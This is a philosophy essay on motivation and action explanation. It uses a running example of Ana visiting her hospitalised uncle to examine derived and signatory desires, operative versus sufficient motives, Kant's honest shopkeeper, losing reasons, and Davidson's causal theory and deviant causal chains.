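Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the distinction between what is good as an end and what is good as a means is different from the distinction between what is good unconditionally and what is good only under some condition. So something can be good because it is pleasant without being good only as a means to pleasure. A meal, for example, might be good as an end, but only if somebody enjoys it. A diner's desire for the meal could have the same form, like Ana's desire to read to her uncle provided he enjoys it.

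### Are instances just means?

Someone might object that realizers are simply means, in a broad sense of the word that many philosophers use. Lerner calls all derived desires instrumental, and Schmidtz writes that we choose constitutive ends "as means to further ends". The broad sense also has a precedent in Aristotle. As Saint-Andre (2022) explains in *Means and Ends*, the phrase of Aristotle's that translators usually render as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and can cover the ingredients of an end as well as its causes.

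We could adopt this usage, but we would need new words to distinguish causing an end from being an instance of it. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, uses "means" in what he calls a broadly causal sense, and he also wants to count doing something as a means to its being true that one does it. He lists this as a separate case because he assumes that nothing causes itself.

The difference also affects what people will accept as a substitute. Suppose Ana's uncle is dozing, and a nurse offers to tell him later that Ana sat with him while he slept. He would be as pleased, and as unlikely to change his will, as if she had stayed. If Ana wanted the visit only as a means to these things, she would have good reason to accept the offer and take her free afternoon. But she would not have kept her promise. The objector is right only that in both cases Ana wants one thing because of another.

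### One visit, one desire?

A more serious objection starts from the fact that visiting her uncle does not cause Ana to keep her promise. If the visit simply *is* keeping her promise, the objection goes, then in wanting to keep it she already wants to visit him. She has one desire described in two ways, so there is no second desire for it to derive from. Dealy's definition of a derived desire might seem to support the objection, since he requires the thing wanted and the thing it is wanted for to be "logically distinct".

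Ana's visit to her uncle's bedside is a single event, but she can want it under one description and not under another. Suppose she finds a note in her diary reading "Saturday: promised uncle", and can't remember what she promised. She wants to do whatever it was, but the note doesn't make her want to visit him until she remembers that she promised a visit. Visiting him and keeping her word are also logically distinct. She could have visited without promising anything, and if she had promised a phone call instead, she could have kept her word without visiting.

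Dealy gives two marks of a derived desire. It tends to vanish as soon as the person loses the belief it depends on, and we can explain it by citing that belief and another desire. His example is Joe, a health nut who would stop wanting to exercise if he stopped believing that exercise was healthy. Ana's desire to go on Saturday has both marks. If she learns that she promised to come on Sunday, her promise stops making her want to go on Saturday, but she values keeping her word as much as before. Her desire to go on Saturday must therefore be distinct from her desire to keep her word.

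Schmidtz's example leads to the same conclusion. A runner and a cyclist may both want exercise. If wanting exercise were the same as wanting a run, the cyclist would want a run too.

The objector could make the weaker claim that "Ana wants to visit" is true but describes no separate state of mind. Dealy agrees that this can happen. He wants a new car, so there is a sense in which he also wants to have a new car *and* an even number of hairs on his head. But he never daydreams about the combination, and an odd number of hairs would not disappoint him. He calls this an "idle" desire. Ana's desire to visit is not idle, since it leads her to look up buses and would leave her dismayed if the ward were closed to visitors. But it adds no force of its own to the 6 points that come from her promise.

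The objection works in some cases. If Ana cared nothing for promises and only wanted to be with her uncle, it would add nothing to say that she wanted to visit him as an instance of being with him.

### Acts as signs

Lerner's believer wants to do right because it would be a sign that he is predestined for salvation. This motive is derived, but it is not instrumental, because if God has already decided whether to save him, doing right cannot change the decision. It is not a realizer either, because being saved does not consist in doing right.

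Dealy, borrowing a term from Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, calls such desires signatory. A signatory desire derives from a desire for something else, because the person believes that what they want is a sign, but not a cause, of that other thing. In his example, Tom has texted Judy to ask if she likes him and wants to receive the reply "Yes", which would be a sign that she likes him but would not make her like him.

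To address the worry that Tom wants only to *know* how Judy feels, Dealy imagines that hackers have encrypted Tom's messages so thoroughly that nobody will ever read them. Tom could learn nothing from a "Yes" that he can't read, but he might still hope that there is one. This seems possible, although he may be hoping only that Judy likes him.

Producing a sign on purpose is usually pointless, as it would be with the uncle's empty lunch plate, but Dealy imagines an exception. Donny believes that an almost infallible predictor has posted him a million dollars if and only if she predicted that he would bowl a strike tonight. Nothing he does now can change whether she posted the money. He has no other use for a strike, and he expects that bowling one would keep him awake all night with worry. Dealy argues that Donny still has a reason to bowl, since he wants a strike and bowling is how to get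 one. But Dealy thinks that such reasons are inferior to reasons that come from intrinsic desires, and that the latter can override them.

Donny's case shows that the strength rule is ambiguous about what counts as a change in probability. A strike would be excellent evidence that the money is coming, which in one sense makes the money much more probable, but it would not affect whether the money comes, because the predictor has already acted. Under the rule, Donny has a strong motive to bowl if we count changes in the evidence, and none if we count only what bowling would cause.

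Ana might also want to make the visit partly as a sign that she is a reliable person, if she hopes she is one. Whether it is a sign depends, as with pleasure, on what reliability is. If it is a trait that causes people to keep their promises, the visit would be evidence that she has it. But if being reliable is just keeping one's promises year after year, the visit would be part of being reliable.

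### Activities that feel like their own end

Some psychologists study something that sounds much like realizer motivation. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues propose that people are intrinsically motivated, in the psychologists' sense, to the degree that they perceive an activity and its goal as fused. Fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal have often gone together, are uniquely connected, are similar, and are close in time.

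In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley give the example of eating a delicious meal. People would find it odd to be asked why they were eating it, and could say only that they wanted to. A candidate having dinner at a job interview, however, knows what the dinner is for.

If fusion depends on a unique connection, giving an activity extra purposes should weaken the fusion. Fishbach and Woolley describe an experiment in which children aged three to five ate fewer carrots or crackers when an adult told them the food would help them read or count. They also describe a study of people watching a late-night news show. Those who thought about what they were learning as they watched were more motivated to watch than those who thought about having something to discuss later.

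Woolley and Fishbach's *It's about time* reports five studies of the delay between an activity and its reward. Earlier rewards increased intrinsic motivation, and the strength of the association between activity and reward helped explain the effect. In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the basic design with 87 students in China. All the students read an extract from *Meditations* and received a basic payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 29. One group expected a 5-yuan bonus as soon as they finished, another expected the same bonus three days later, and the third expected no bonus.

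Before any bonuses arrived, the students answered seven questions about how much they had enjoyed the reading and whether they would choose to continue. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.15 for an immediate bonus, 4.41 for a delayed one and 3.77 for none. The difference between the immediate and delayed groups was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the difference between the delayed and no-bonus groups was not (p = 0.073).

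Liu and colleagues worried that students who were looking forward to the money might have mistaken that feeling for interest in the book, so they ran a second experiment. Three days later, 58 students came back to read another extract. By then, the immediate group had already received their bonus and expected nothing more, while the delayed group were about to be paid. If anticipation were the whole explanation, the delayed group should now have given the higher ratings. But the immediate group's ratings were still higher, at 5.18 to 4.41. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers accept that it does not completely rule out this explanation.

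Even taken at face value, these findings concern how closely people associate an activity with its goal, and a means can feel like an end in itself. Receiving 5 yuan is an effect of having done the reading, no matter how soon the money arrives. One of Fishbach and Woolley's examples is the gambler, for whom pursuing wealth and pulling the lever have become one exciting activity, but pulling the lever is still only a means to wealth.

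An act can also be an instance of an end without feeling like one, as when Ana keeps her promise while glancing at the clock.

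## Having a motive and acting on it

A motive is operative in a decision if the agent acts on it, rather than merely having it. Suppose Ana hopes to inherit her uncle's money, but she visits him to give him some company and to keep her promise, not for the money. Her concern for his comfort and her wish to keep her word are operative. Her hope of inheriting is a motive she has but doesn't act on.

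The same motive can be operative in one decision and not in another. Ana might send her uncle an expensive birthday present because of the will, and visit him in hospital for unrelated reasons. Derived motives can be operative too. Ana's desire to catch the one o'clock bus is operative when she runs down the street.

The *operative intrinsic motivation* for a choice is the intrinsic motive that gives rise to the derived motives behind that choice. If Ana catches the bus and makes the visit for the sake of her uncle's comfort, her concern for his comfort is her operative intrinsic motivation. If she is also going because she promised, she has two operative intrinsic motivations. This is a working definition, since philosophers do not seem to have agreed on one.

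A choice can serve an intrinsic motive that isn't the operative one. The visit would serve Ana's hope of inheriting whether or not she goes for the money.

In arguing that motives matter to criminal liability, *The Unity of Motive* (Guver, 2024) defines them differently, as a person's "focal desires", meaning the desires whose satisfaction completes what the person set out to do. Catching the bus is therefore not Ana's motive, because she has not finished when she catches it. The account is less helpful in deciding whether her motive is to keep her promise or to comfort her uncle, since the same few hours at his bedside would satisfy both desires. If she goes for the money, it has the odd result that she would not complete what she set out to do until somebody read the will, perhaps ten years later. We could accept this by treating the visit as one step in a longer project, but then we would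 have to know about the project before we could identify the motive.

### Thinking only about the means

An agent can act on an intrinsic motive while thinking only about the means. Suppose Ana is looking for her bus pass and trying to remember whether the bus still stops outside the post office. She is not thinking about her uncle, but she is thinking about the bus because she wants him to have company.

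Sinhababu explains such cases by the effect of desire on attention. A man may know enough to work out how to get into his house without a key, but not put the facts together until he is locked out and wants to get in. His desire directs his attention to the back window, and he need not also think about how pleasant it would be indoors. Finlay could go further, because he thinks that desiring an end consists of mental activity aimed at bringing it about. On his view, Ana's thinking about the bus stop is part of her wanting her uncle to be comfortable.

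People can even act on a motive without thinking about the means. Sinhababu discusses Sarah Paul's example of a driver who gets home on autopilot. The driver wants to get home and drives there intentionally while thinking about something else. An operative motive therefore need not be conscious, although it is occurrent in the broad sense that it plays some part in the agent's mind.

### Similar terms in Frankfurt, Scanlon and Raz

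Harry Frankfurt calls a desire *effective* if it moves a person all the way to action, and he identifies a person's will with their effective desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who wants to go to France and also wants not to go, where only one of the desires can be effective. Similarly, Ana's desire to make the visit is effective and her desire for a free afternoon is not. But we can't tell from this whether she went for her uncle's comfort, her promise or the money, since each is a motive for visiting. The word "operative" is more useful for distinguishing between these motives.

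Frankfurt also described a doctor who wants to know what his addicted patients feel. According to notes from Pomona College, the doctor wants to crave the drug but does not want this motive to move him to take it.

T. M. Scanlon's term *operative reason* is closer. Allan Gibbard explains it as a person's reason for doing what she does, and gives the example of a woman who takes up smoking because it would freak out her parents. We can accept that this was her reason without thinking it is any reason to smoke. So an operative reason is what the earlier sections called a motivating reason. It is something the agent takes to count in favour of the act, whereas an operative motive is a state of wanting.

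The difference matters because people can have the same operative reason but different motives. Ana's reason for going might be that a visit would please her uncle. She might care about pleasing him for his own sake, or only so that he doesn't change his will. So we could know her operative reason without knowing her operative intrinsic motivation.

Joseph Raz uses "operative reason" differently, in contrast to auxiliary reasons, which help to identify what an operative reason requires. Ana's promise is an operative reason in this sense. The fact that her uncle is on the third floor is an auxiliary reason, because it bears on what she should do only if she has some reason to see him. Raz would still count her promise as an operative reason if she had broken it and gone to the cinema.

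### Six things a motive can be

People often infer that someone acted on a motive because they had it, or that they would not have acted without the motive because they acted on it. The table separates six properties a motive can have, using Ana's hope of inheriting as the example.

| Property | Meaning | Ana's hope of inheriting has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Possessed | The agent has the motive | she wants the money, even when she is asleep |
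| Occurrent | It is playing some part in the agent's mind | the will crosses her mind on the bus |
| Operative | The agent acts on it | she goes at least partly for the money |
| Necessary | The agent would not have made the choice without it | she would have stayed at home if she had not cared about the money |
| Sufficient | The agent would have made the choice with no other motive in its favour | she would have gone even if she had disliked him and promised nothing |
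| The only one operative | The agent acts on it and on no other motive | she goes just for the money |

A motive can be operative without being sufficient. Sinhababu gives the example of Jane, a poor woman who receives a marriage proposal from an old, grey and very kind king. She would like to marry him for his kindness, but she knows that she would have refused him if he had been a commoner, and wishing that she cared more about kindness doesn't make her care more. According to Sinhababu, the king's kindness can be part of her reason for marrying him, but only part.

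A motive can also be sufficient for an action without being the one the person acts on. Kieran Setiya observed that an author might see writing a book as a route to personal satisfaction, professional advancement and a kind of immortality, but write it for only one of these. Sinhababu explains this by supposing that the author has a further desire about which motive to act on. If he is embarrassed by his wish for immortality, his desire not to write for that reason can keep the wish from moving him, even if the wish is his strongest motive for writing. He then writes from the desire for satisfaction alone.

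Sinhababu thinks people rarely manage this. The desire not to act on the unwelcome motive must be strong enough to hold it back, and the welcome motive must be strong enough to produce the action by itself. The person must also know which motive is about to move him. Someone may sincerely want not to make sexist decisions, believe that he isn't making one, and be wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Motive, Unconscious* describes the same kind of mistake as a form of self-deception, in which a person invents a creditable motive to hide the real one. Ana's beliefs about her motives are therefore some evidence of which are operative, but not conclusive evidence.

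A motive can be the only one a person acts on even if she would have done the same thing without it. Ana may go only because she promised, even though she would have gone for her uncle's sake if she had promised nothing.

Finally, a motive can be necessary for a choice without being operative in it. Suppose Ana's interest in the will once led her to ring her uncle's neighbour every month, and the neighbour told her about his operation. Without that interest, she would not have known he was in hospital, so she would not have gone. But when she heard the news, she may have thought only of him lying awake on a noisy ward.

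### Would she have gone without it?

We can't reliably tell whether a motive was operative by asking whether the person would have acted without it, as an example with numbers shows. Suppose Ana's concern for her uncle's comfort still favours the visit with a force of 5. She is only two-thirds sure that she promised to come this Saturday, so her desire to keep her word, which has a strength of 6, has a force of 4. She has also begun to worry about the will. She now thinks a visit would raise her chance of inheriting by 0.15, so her desire to inherit, which has a strength of 20, has a force of 3. The total in favour is 12, and she goes if this is more than the total force of whatever counts against going.

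If she had planned only to tidy the kitchen, her reason to stay at home might have a force of 2. Any one of the three motives would then be sufficient, since even the inheritance has a force of 3. None would be necessary, because any two come to at least 7. If a motive were operative only when she would have stayed at home without it, none of her motives would be operative. We would have to say that she spent the afternoon at the hospital without acting on any of them, even though each was sufficient to make her go.

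Now suppose that she has been looking forward to a free afternoon for weeks, and her reluctance to go has a force of 7.5. Without her concern for his comfort, her motives for going would total 7 and she would stay at home. Without the promise they would total 8, and without the inheritance 9, so in either case she would still go. Only the comfort motive is necessary, so on this test it would be the only operative motive. But it has a force of 5 and could not have overcome her reluctance by itself, so at least one of the others must have helped.

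Theorists of causation have faced the same difficulty. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither caused the damage. One solution is to look for a *minimal sufficient set*, which is a set of causes that are together enough to produce the effect but would not be enough if any one were removed. This test would count one of Ana's motives as operative if it belongs to at least one such set.

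| Cost of going | Sufficient alone | Necessary | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | each of the three | none | comfort; promise; inheritance |
| 4.5 | comfort | none | comfort; promise + inheritance |
| 7.5 | none | comfort | comfort + promise; comfort + inheritance |
| 8.5 | none | comfort and promise | comfort + promise |
| 10 | none | all three | comfort + promise + inheritance |

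This is an improvement. When the afternoon is worth 2 or 7.5 to Ana, every motive belongs to some minimal sufficient set, so we no longer have to say that she acted on nothing, or on a motive too weak to move her. But the inheritance belongs to no such set when the afternoon is worth 8.5, and belongs to one again at 10. It is hard to believe that the money moves Ana at 10 but not at 8.5 if she wants it just as much and connects it with the visit in the same way. The test identifies the motives that could have been enough, given what the afternoon is worth to her, and these may not be the ones she acted on.

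A deeper problem is that we assumed in all these sums that the three motives were at work. Suppose Ana is ashamed of thinking about the will, and her wish not to visit for money keeps that motive from affecting her choice. Visiting requires a force of 7.5, and she goes for her uncle's comfort and her promise, which together have a force of 9. If we listed the motives she has and added up their forces as before, the inheritance and her uncle's comfort would still form a minimal sufficient set. To leave the inheritance out, we would already have to know that it was not at work, which is what we wanted to find out with the test.

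So we can't define an operative motive as one that was necessary for the choice, or as one that belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Both tests may still provide useful evidence. If a motive is too weak to have made a difference, whatever sacrifice the act might plausibly have required, we have some reason to look for the explanation elsewhere.

### Do several motives choose together?

Adding up forces also assumes that Ana's motives combine to produce a choice. Stephen Ellis, in *Multiple Objectives* (2001), argues that the standard theory of action needs a better account of how motives combine. The theory holds that people do what best satisfies their "activated" desires, given their activated beliefs. That is clear enough when somebody has one objective. When several objectives favour different options, we also need to know how the desires together determine the choice.

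Suppose Ana could visit on Saturday, as she promised, or on Sunday, when the ward is quieter and her uncle would enjoy her company more. She might weigh her promise against his comfort, as the strength rule implies. Or she might decide that she must go on the promised day, and never compare the two. Her concern for his comfort, however strong, would then play no part in her choice of day.

The same could be true even when all her motives agree. If Ana habitually keeps her promises unless something serious prevents it, she may go on Saturday without adding up the value of her uncle's comfort and the inheritance. Comparing a total of 12 for going with 2 against would predict her behaviour correctly but misdescribe how she chose. "Activated" is a useful word for part of the difference between having a motive and acting on it, but an agent may still reject the option that an activated desire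 favours.

### The honest shopkeeper

Which motive an agent acted on is central to a debate about Immanuel Kant, who held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who does not overcharge an inexperienced customer. Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, supposes that the shopkeeper wants to deal fairly because it is her duty, but also knows that cheating would be bad for business. Either motive alone would have been enough. Philosophers call such an act overdetermined, and Ana's visit is also overdetermined when it costs her only 2.

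According to Banham (2011) in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, Henson thought that Kant could have given any of three answers when asked whether the shopkeeper acted from duty. Kant could have said yes, because respect for duty was present and would have been enough. He could have said no, because she also had inclinations to do the same thing. Or he could have said that the presence of both motives does not show which one she acted on.

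Henson largely set the last answer aside and connected the other two with different ideas of moral worth. On the "fitness report" model, praising an act for its moral worth is like certifying that the person was in good moral condition, so it is enough that the motive of duty was present and sufficient. On the "battle" model, it is like honouring someone for a victory over temptation, so duty must have been the only motive. Kant's example of a man who helps others even though sorrow has left him without any sympathy seems to fit the battle model.

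Neither model requires us to find out which of her motives the shopkeeper acted on. The fitness report model tests for a sufficient moral motive, and the battle model tests for any other motive. But a person with two motives may act on only one of them, even if the other would have been sufficient. The answer that Henson set aside seems to be the right account of what moved her.

In her reply to Henson, Barbara Herman holds that an overdetermined act can have moral worth if duty is its *primary* motive. The shopkeeper may also want to make a profit, provided that duty is the motive on which she acts. But it is hard to explain what "primary" means. The notes on Herman from Pomona College raise this question and suggest that she means only that duty can coexist with other motives. It can, but a duty motive could also coexist with the profit motive without contributing to the shopkeeper's choice.

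Herman also argues that duty can serve as a "limiting condition", which rules out wrong acts, while other motives determine which of the remaining acts a person chooses. The Pomona notes compare it to a concern for economy. Somebody who needs a car may reject an expensive model for the sake of economy, but does not buy a car in order to be economical. Similarly, Ana would not have visited if she had thought it wrong, but it doesn't follow that she went because it was permissible. Her concern to avoid wrongdoing may have been active when she considered whether to go, without being a motive on which she went.

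Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman are both wrong to treat motives as pulls of different strengths. He points out that the shopkeeper's moral motive might be sufficient when honesty is profitable but fail when it is not. Ana's case shows this if we leave out her concern for her uncle's comfort. Her promise has a force of 4, which is sufficient to outweigh the 2 against visiting even if she has nothing to inherit. But suppose her uncle has told her that he will disinherit anyone who sees him in a hospital gown. If the inheritance now counts against the visit with a force of 3, the total against it is 5, so her promise is no longer sufficient and she stays at home.

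Simmons thinks Kant is concerned with the shopkeeper's maxim, the principle on which she acts. She might act on "I shall always be honest" or on "I shall always be honest unless it costs me money". These lead to the same behaviour while honesty pays. If she has really adopted the principle of honesty, Simmons says, the profit motive plays no part in bringing about her act, even though it would have been sufficient. This is a clear case of someone having a sufficient motive that is not operative. But we still need to know what makes it true that she acted on one principle and not the other, and that question seems no easier than the one about motives.

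Noa Latham raises a more basic objection. According to *Kant on duty in the groundwork* (2012), Latham argues that we cannot make sense of someone who has several motives for an act but is moved by only one of them. If so, an agent acts from duty only when they have no other motive for the act. The paper disagrees with this conclusion, but also argues that Herman's position fails if moral motives always work as causes. It proposes that we can still judge whether duty determined an act even when other motives were present.

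Latham's objection is easy to answer for motives that Ana has never connected with the visit. If she wants the inheritance and knows that her uncle is touchy, but has never put these thoughts together, the money cannot be why she goes. The objection is harder to answer when she has made the connection. Sinhababu's account of how one desire can hold another back shows that, even on a causal view, she might then have the motive and not act on it. It does not show that this happens often, or that people sometimes fail to act on a motive when nothing is holding it back.

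Whether someone acted on a motive is a separate question from whether that motive deserves credit. Isserow, in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, notes that acts of compassion also seem to have moral worth, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that only duty confers it. But someone who admires compassion still needs to know whether the visitor acted from it or merely felt it.

### Motives that lose

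Ana's desire for a free afternoon counted against the visit, but she went anyway, so the desire was not operative in her decision to go. Still, it would be strange if an account of her decision left it out entirely. Jonathan Dancy called such reasons "defeated motivators" and said that they still influence the person who acts against them.

Payton (2014), in *Con-Reasons and the Causal Theory of Action*, argues that reasons against an action can help explain it. He imagines that he keeps writing a paper although he also has reasons to take a nap. He would obviously have kept writing without those reasons, so they explain nothing if the test is whether he would have acted differently without them. Payton replies that this test is too crude. Reasons explain what we do partly through their strength, so we also have to ask what would have happened if the reasons for a nap had been stronger, or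 the reasons for writing weaker.

How easily Ana's free afternoon passes this broader test depends on its force. If it has a force of 7.5 against a total of 12, she would have stayed at home had she wanted it a little under twice as much. If it has a force of 2, she would have had to want it more than six times as much. Payton accepts that there may be limits on how far we can vary the strength of a reason and still learn something about the actual choice, but he does not say exactly where they lie.

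David-Hillel Ruben thinks that losing reasons, those outweighed by other reasons, are a serious problem for the view that reasons cause actions. He adapts the old puzzle about an ass between two piles of hay by making one pile much more attractive. The ass goes straight to that pile, just as it would have done if the other had not been there. The attractions of the worse pile are supposed to weigh with the ass, but they do not affect what it does, or when or how it does it. They might cause something else, such as regret, but that would not explain how they bear on the choice. Ruben concludes that losing reasons are not causes. Since a reason that loses today could win tomorrow, he thinks winning reasons are not causes either.

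Payton disputes Donald Davidson's suggestion that anyone who takes reasons to be causes will naturally expect the strongest reasons to be the strongest causes. Payton argues that this does not follow, just as it does not follow from bachelors being male that the tidiest bachelors are the tidiest males. A reason can count heavily in someone's deliberation without having an equally strong effect on what they do, as happens when people act against their better judgement.

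Payton also doubts that Ruben's cases are possible. If the ass considers the worse pile, that should take time, so it would probably have set off sooner with only one pile. If it doesn't consider the worse pile, and would have behaved the same however attractive that pile was, then it is unclear in what sense the pile mattered to it. This is a good reply to the example of the ass, but it is less conclusive about people, who may notice a weak objection to something they have already begun to do.

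Even if Payton is right, a losing motive helps to explain a choice differently from an operative one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reason can explain an action without having motivated the agent, and the strength of Ana's desire for a free afternoon could be such a reason. It explains why her promise alone was not enough to get her to the hospital, though she did not go there in order to have a free afternoon. She could still act on that desire later by leaving the ward at four to have an hour to herself.

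## What makes a motive the one acted on

Suppose Ana is on the bus to visit her uncle. She thinks about the inheritance, but she is going for his comfort and not for the money. Something must make this true, and asking what she would have done without each motive does not reliably show what it is. Davidson proposes that the difference is causal, a view he first argued for in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this view, Ana's concern for her uncle's comfort causes her to go, and her interest in the money does not.

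### Davidson's argument

The desire in a primary reason is what Davidson calls a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind, and the belief is that the act in question is of that kind. Pro attitudes include moral principles, tastes and passing fancies. They need not involve judging the act worth doing. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea. If Ana visits her uncle because she promised, her primary reason is that she values keeping her word and believes that this visit would keep it.

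A primary reason explains an act only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that someone is home. He has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. Wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

Ana has a primary reason corresponding to each of her three motives, so we still need to know which of them explains her visit. Davidson's argument that it must be a cause of the visit has five steps:

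1. A person can have a reason for an act, and do the act, without doing it for that reason.
2. So acting for a reason involves more than having the reason and doing what it favours.
3. What we need to add is that the person acted *because* they had the reason.
4. Causation gives this "because" a meaning we understand, and nobody has offered a satisfactory alternative.
5. So the reason for which a person acts is a cause of the act.

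The argument needs only one clear case of a reason that someone has but does not act on. The easy cases are people who never put a desire and a belief together. Davidson notes that we shouldn't expect people always to act on their reasons, any more than we expect them to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. In his harder case, someone poisons Charles, aware that he wants both to save Charles pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely believe that he acted from mercy, and be wrong. If he can be wrong about which motive made him do it, there must be a fact about which one did.

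Davidson's argument for a causal account depends mostly on the claim that there is no satisfactory alternative. A. I. Melden had suggested that we explain why a driver raises his arm by describing the act as signalling and pointing out that he is approaching a turn and knows he ought to signal. Davidson replies that this gives the driver a reason to raise his arm but does not show that it was his reason, since he might have been waving to a friend. Fritts makes the general point in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that an account of reasons has to connect them with what the agent actually does, as well as with what she ought to do.

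In *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, Kietzmann (2022) credits this "master argument" with making the causal view dominant. But the argument relies on the lack of a better explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

### Can a reason be a cause?

Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson had to answer them first. One objection was that desires and beliefs are states, while causes are events. He replied that we often name a state as a cause, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually a related event too, such as a driver noticing his turn coming up.

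Another objection was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light seems connected by meaning to turning it on. Davidson answered that causal relations hold between events however we describe them. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but something still caused the fire.

Critics also pointed out that causes seem to require laws, and that no law connects reasons with actions, since people do not always keep their promises. Davidson accepted this, but denied that we need to know a law to identify a cause. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, even if they cannot predict which blows will break which windows. The relevant law may not even mention rocks or windows. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*,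 the law that connects them will not mention newspaper pages. Similarly, Ana's promise could have caused her visit even if no law of psychology mentions promises.

These replies show that reasons can be causes, but not that being a cause is enough to make something the reason for which a person acted.

### Deviant causal chains

In his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this sort of route from a reason to a movement a deviant causal chain. Bill Brewer takes the example to show that acting for a reason requires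 more than the reason's making sense of the act and causing it.

The climber's hand slips unintentionally, but a causal chain can also be deviant when the act is fully intentional. Suppose it occurs to Ana that a visit would protect her inheritance. She is ashamed of the thought, resolves to be a better niece, and goes. Her desire for the money and her belief about the visit have caused her to do what would serve that desire, but she isn't going for the money. So a motive can cause an act without being the operative motive, even if the operative motive is always a cause.

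Davidson never claimed that his two conditions were sufficient. He thought the reason must cause the act in the right way, and wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Defenders of the Humean theory usually just add the phrase "in the right way". *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) includes it in the standard version of the theory, but argues that no plausible version is likely to be very simple.

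### Attempts to say what the right way is

David Armstrong proposed that events must unfold roughly as they do in the agent's own reasoning. This helps with Daniel Bennett's example, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The killer's reasoning did not include the pigs. Davidson was unsure whether the proposal dealt with such cases, where things go wrong after the agent has acted. He was sure that it did not help with the climber, where things go wrong between the reasons and the act. Requiring that the climber's belief and desire first produce a desire to loosen his hold does not help either, since that desire might unnerve him just as badly.

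Christopher Peacocke developed a better suggestion in the 1970s, that the behaviour must be sensitive to the details of what the agent wants and believes. If the climber had believed that he had to pull a cord with his left hand, his nervousness would still have opened his right hand. If he had let go on purpose, a different belief would have produced a different movement. Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance is similar, although he offered it as an alternative to causal theories. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the wheel for some time, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to correct its course.

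Sensitivity also gives the right result for Ana's shame. If she had learned that a letter would protect the inheritance better than a visit, a desire for the money would have led her to write a letter, but her shame would still have led her to visit the ward. So she acted on her shame, even though the money started the process that got her there.

Peacocke himself raised a well-known problem for this suggestion. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and decides each time to produce the matching movement. The movements are perfectly sensitive to what the person intends, but it is doubtful that the person is acting. We could exclude chains that pass through somebody else's decisions, though this looks more like an ad hoc fix than an explanation. Still, sensitivity captures most of what we want from "in the right way". A motive that someone acts on both sets them going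 and directs them towards what they want.

### Aims without causes

George Wilson, Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler think it is a mistake to look for the right kind of cause. On their view, if we say that Ana went to the hospital to comfort her uncle, we are saying what her visit was for, not what produced it. Philosophers call such explanations purposive or teleological. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, defends a version in which a reason explanation cites the value at which the behaviour aims. Causalists also accept that we explain actions by their aims. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, defines their position as the view that these explanations are both teleological and causal.

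Deviant causal chains provide the best argument for the purposive view. Whatever causes we list, it seems possible to describe someone who has them all but is not acting in order to get what he wants. Adding that he acted in order to get it would repair the causal account only by assuming what it was meant to explain. Perhaps we keep failing because having an aim does not consist in any pattern of causes.

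On this view, Ana went for her uncle's comfort if her visit aimed at his comfort and not at the money. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that Davidson would regard this as an early stage of his own theory. He would agree that acting intentionally is acting in order to do something, and would then analyse "in order to" in terms of causation by beliefs and desires. Unless Wilson can say more about what having an aim involves, the two sides may disagree only about where to stop the analysis.

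According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Free Will and Action Explanation*, Sehon decides what someone's aim was by asking three questions. He asks whether the behaviour was an appropriate way for the agent to achieve the goal, given her circumstances and beliefs, whether the goal was of value to her, and whether these facts support the right claims about what she would have done if the goal had required something else. In Ana's case, the visit would be an appropriate way to achieve any of her three goals, and she values all of them, so only the last question can distinguish between them. If she was aiming at the money, she would have written a letter if getting it had required one. Causalists look for the same pattern when they ask whether a motive steered the act. They will add that something must explain why her behaviour follows one goal and not the others, and that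 the obvious candidate is a desire that causes the behaviour.

On Carl Ginet's alternative view, Ana goes because she promised if, as she goes, she intends to keep her promise by going, whether or not that intention caused her to set out. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have all met the original challenge, since each has named something other than causation that distinguishes the reason acted on from the person's other reasons. But he raises a new challenge, which is to explain why people often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to understand if reasons cause actions, but without a causal connection it looks like an enormous coincidence.

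Wilson treats the related fact that people do not act without an objective as fundamental. Stoutland (2007) quotes Sehon as accepting that the principles of common-sense psychology hold reliably of human beings as "a brute, irreducible fact". Capraru finds this hard to believe, because people's rationality varies and we can explain the variation. He imagines being short of sleep and eating a whole meringue pie that he had meant to share with his guests. The next day, after sleeping well, he eats sensibly. Because the night's sleep explains his good sense on the second day, it would be odd to call that good sense a fundamental fact.

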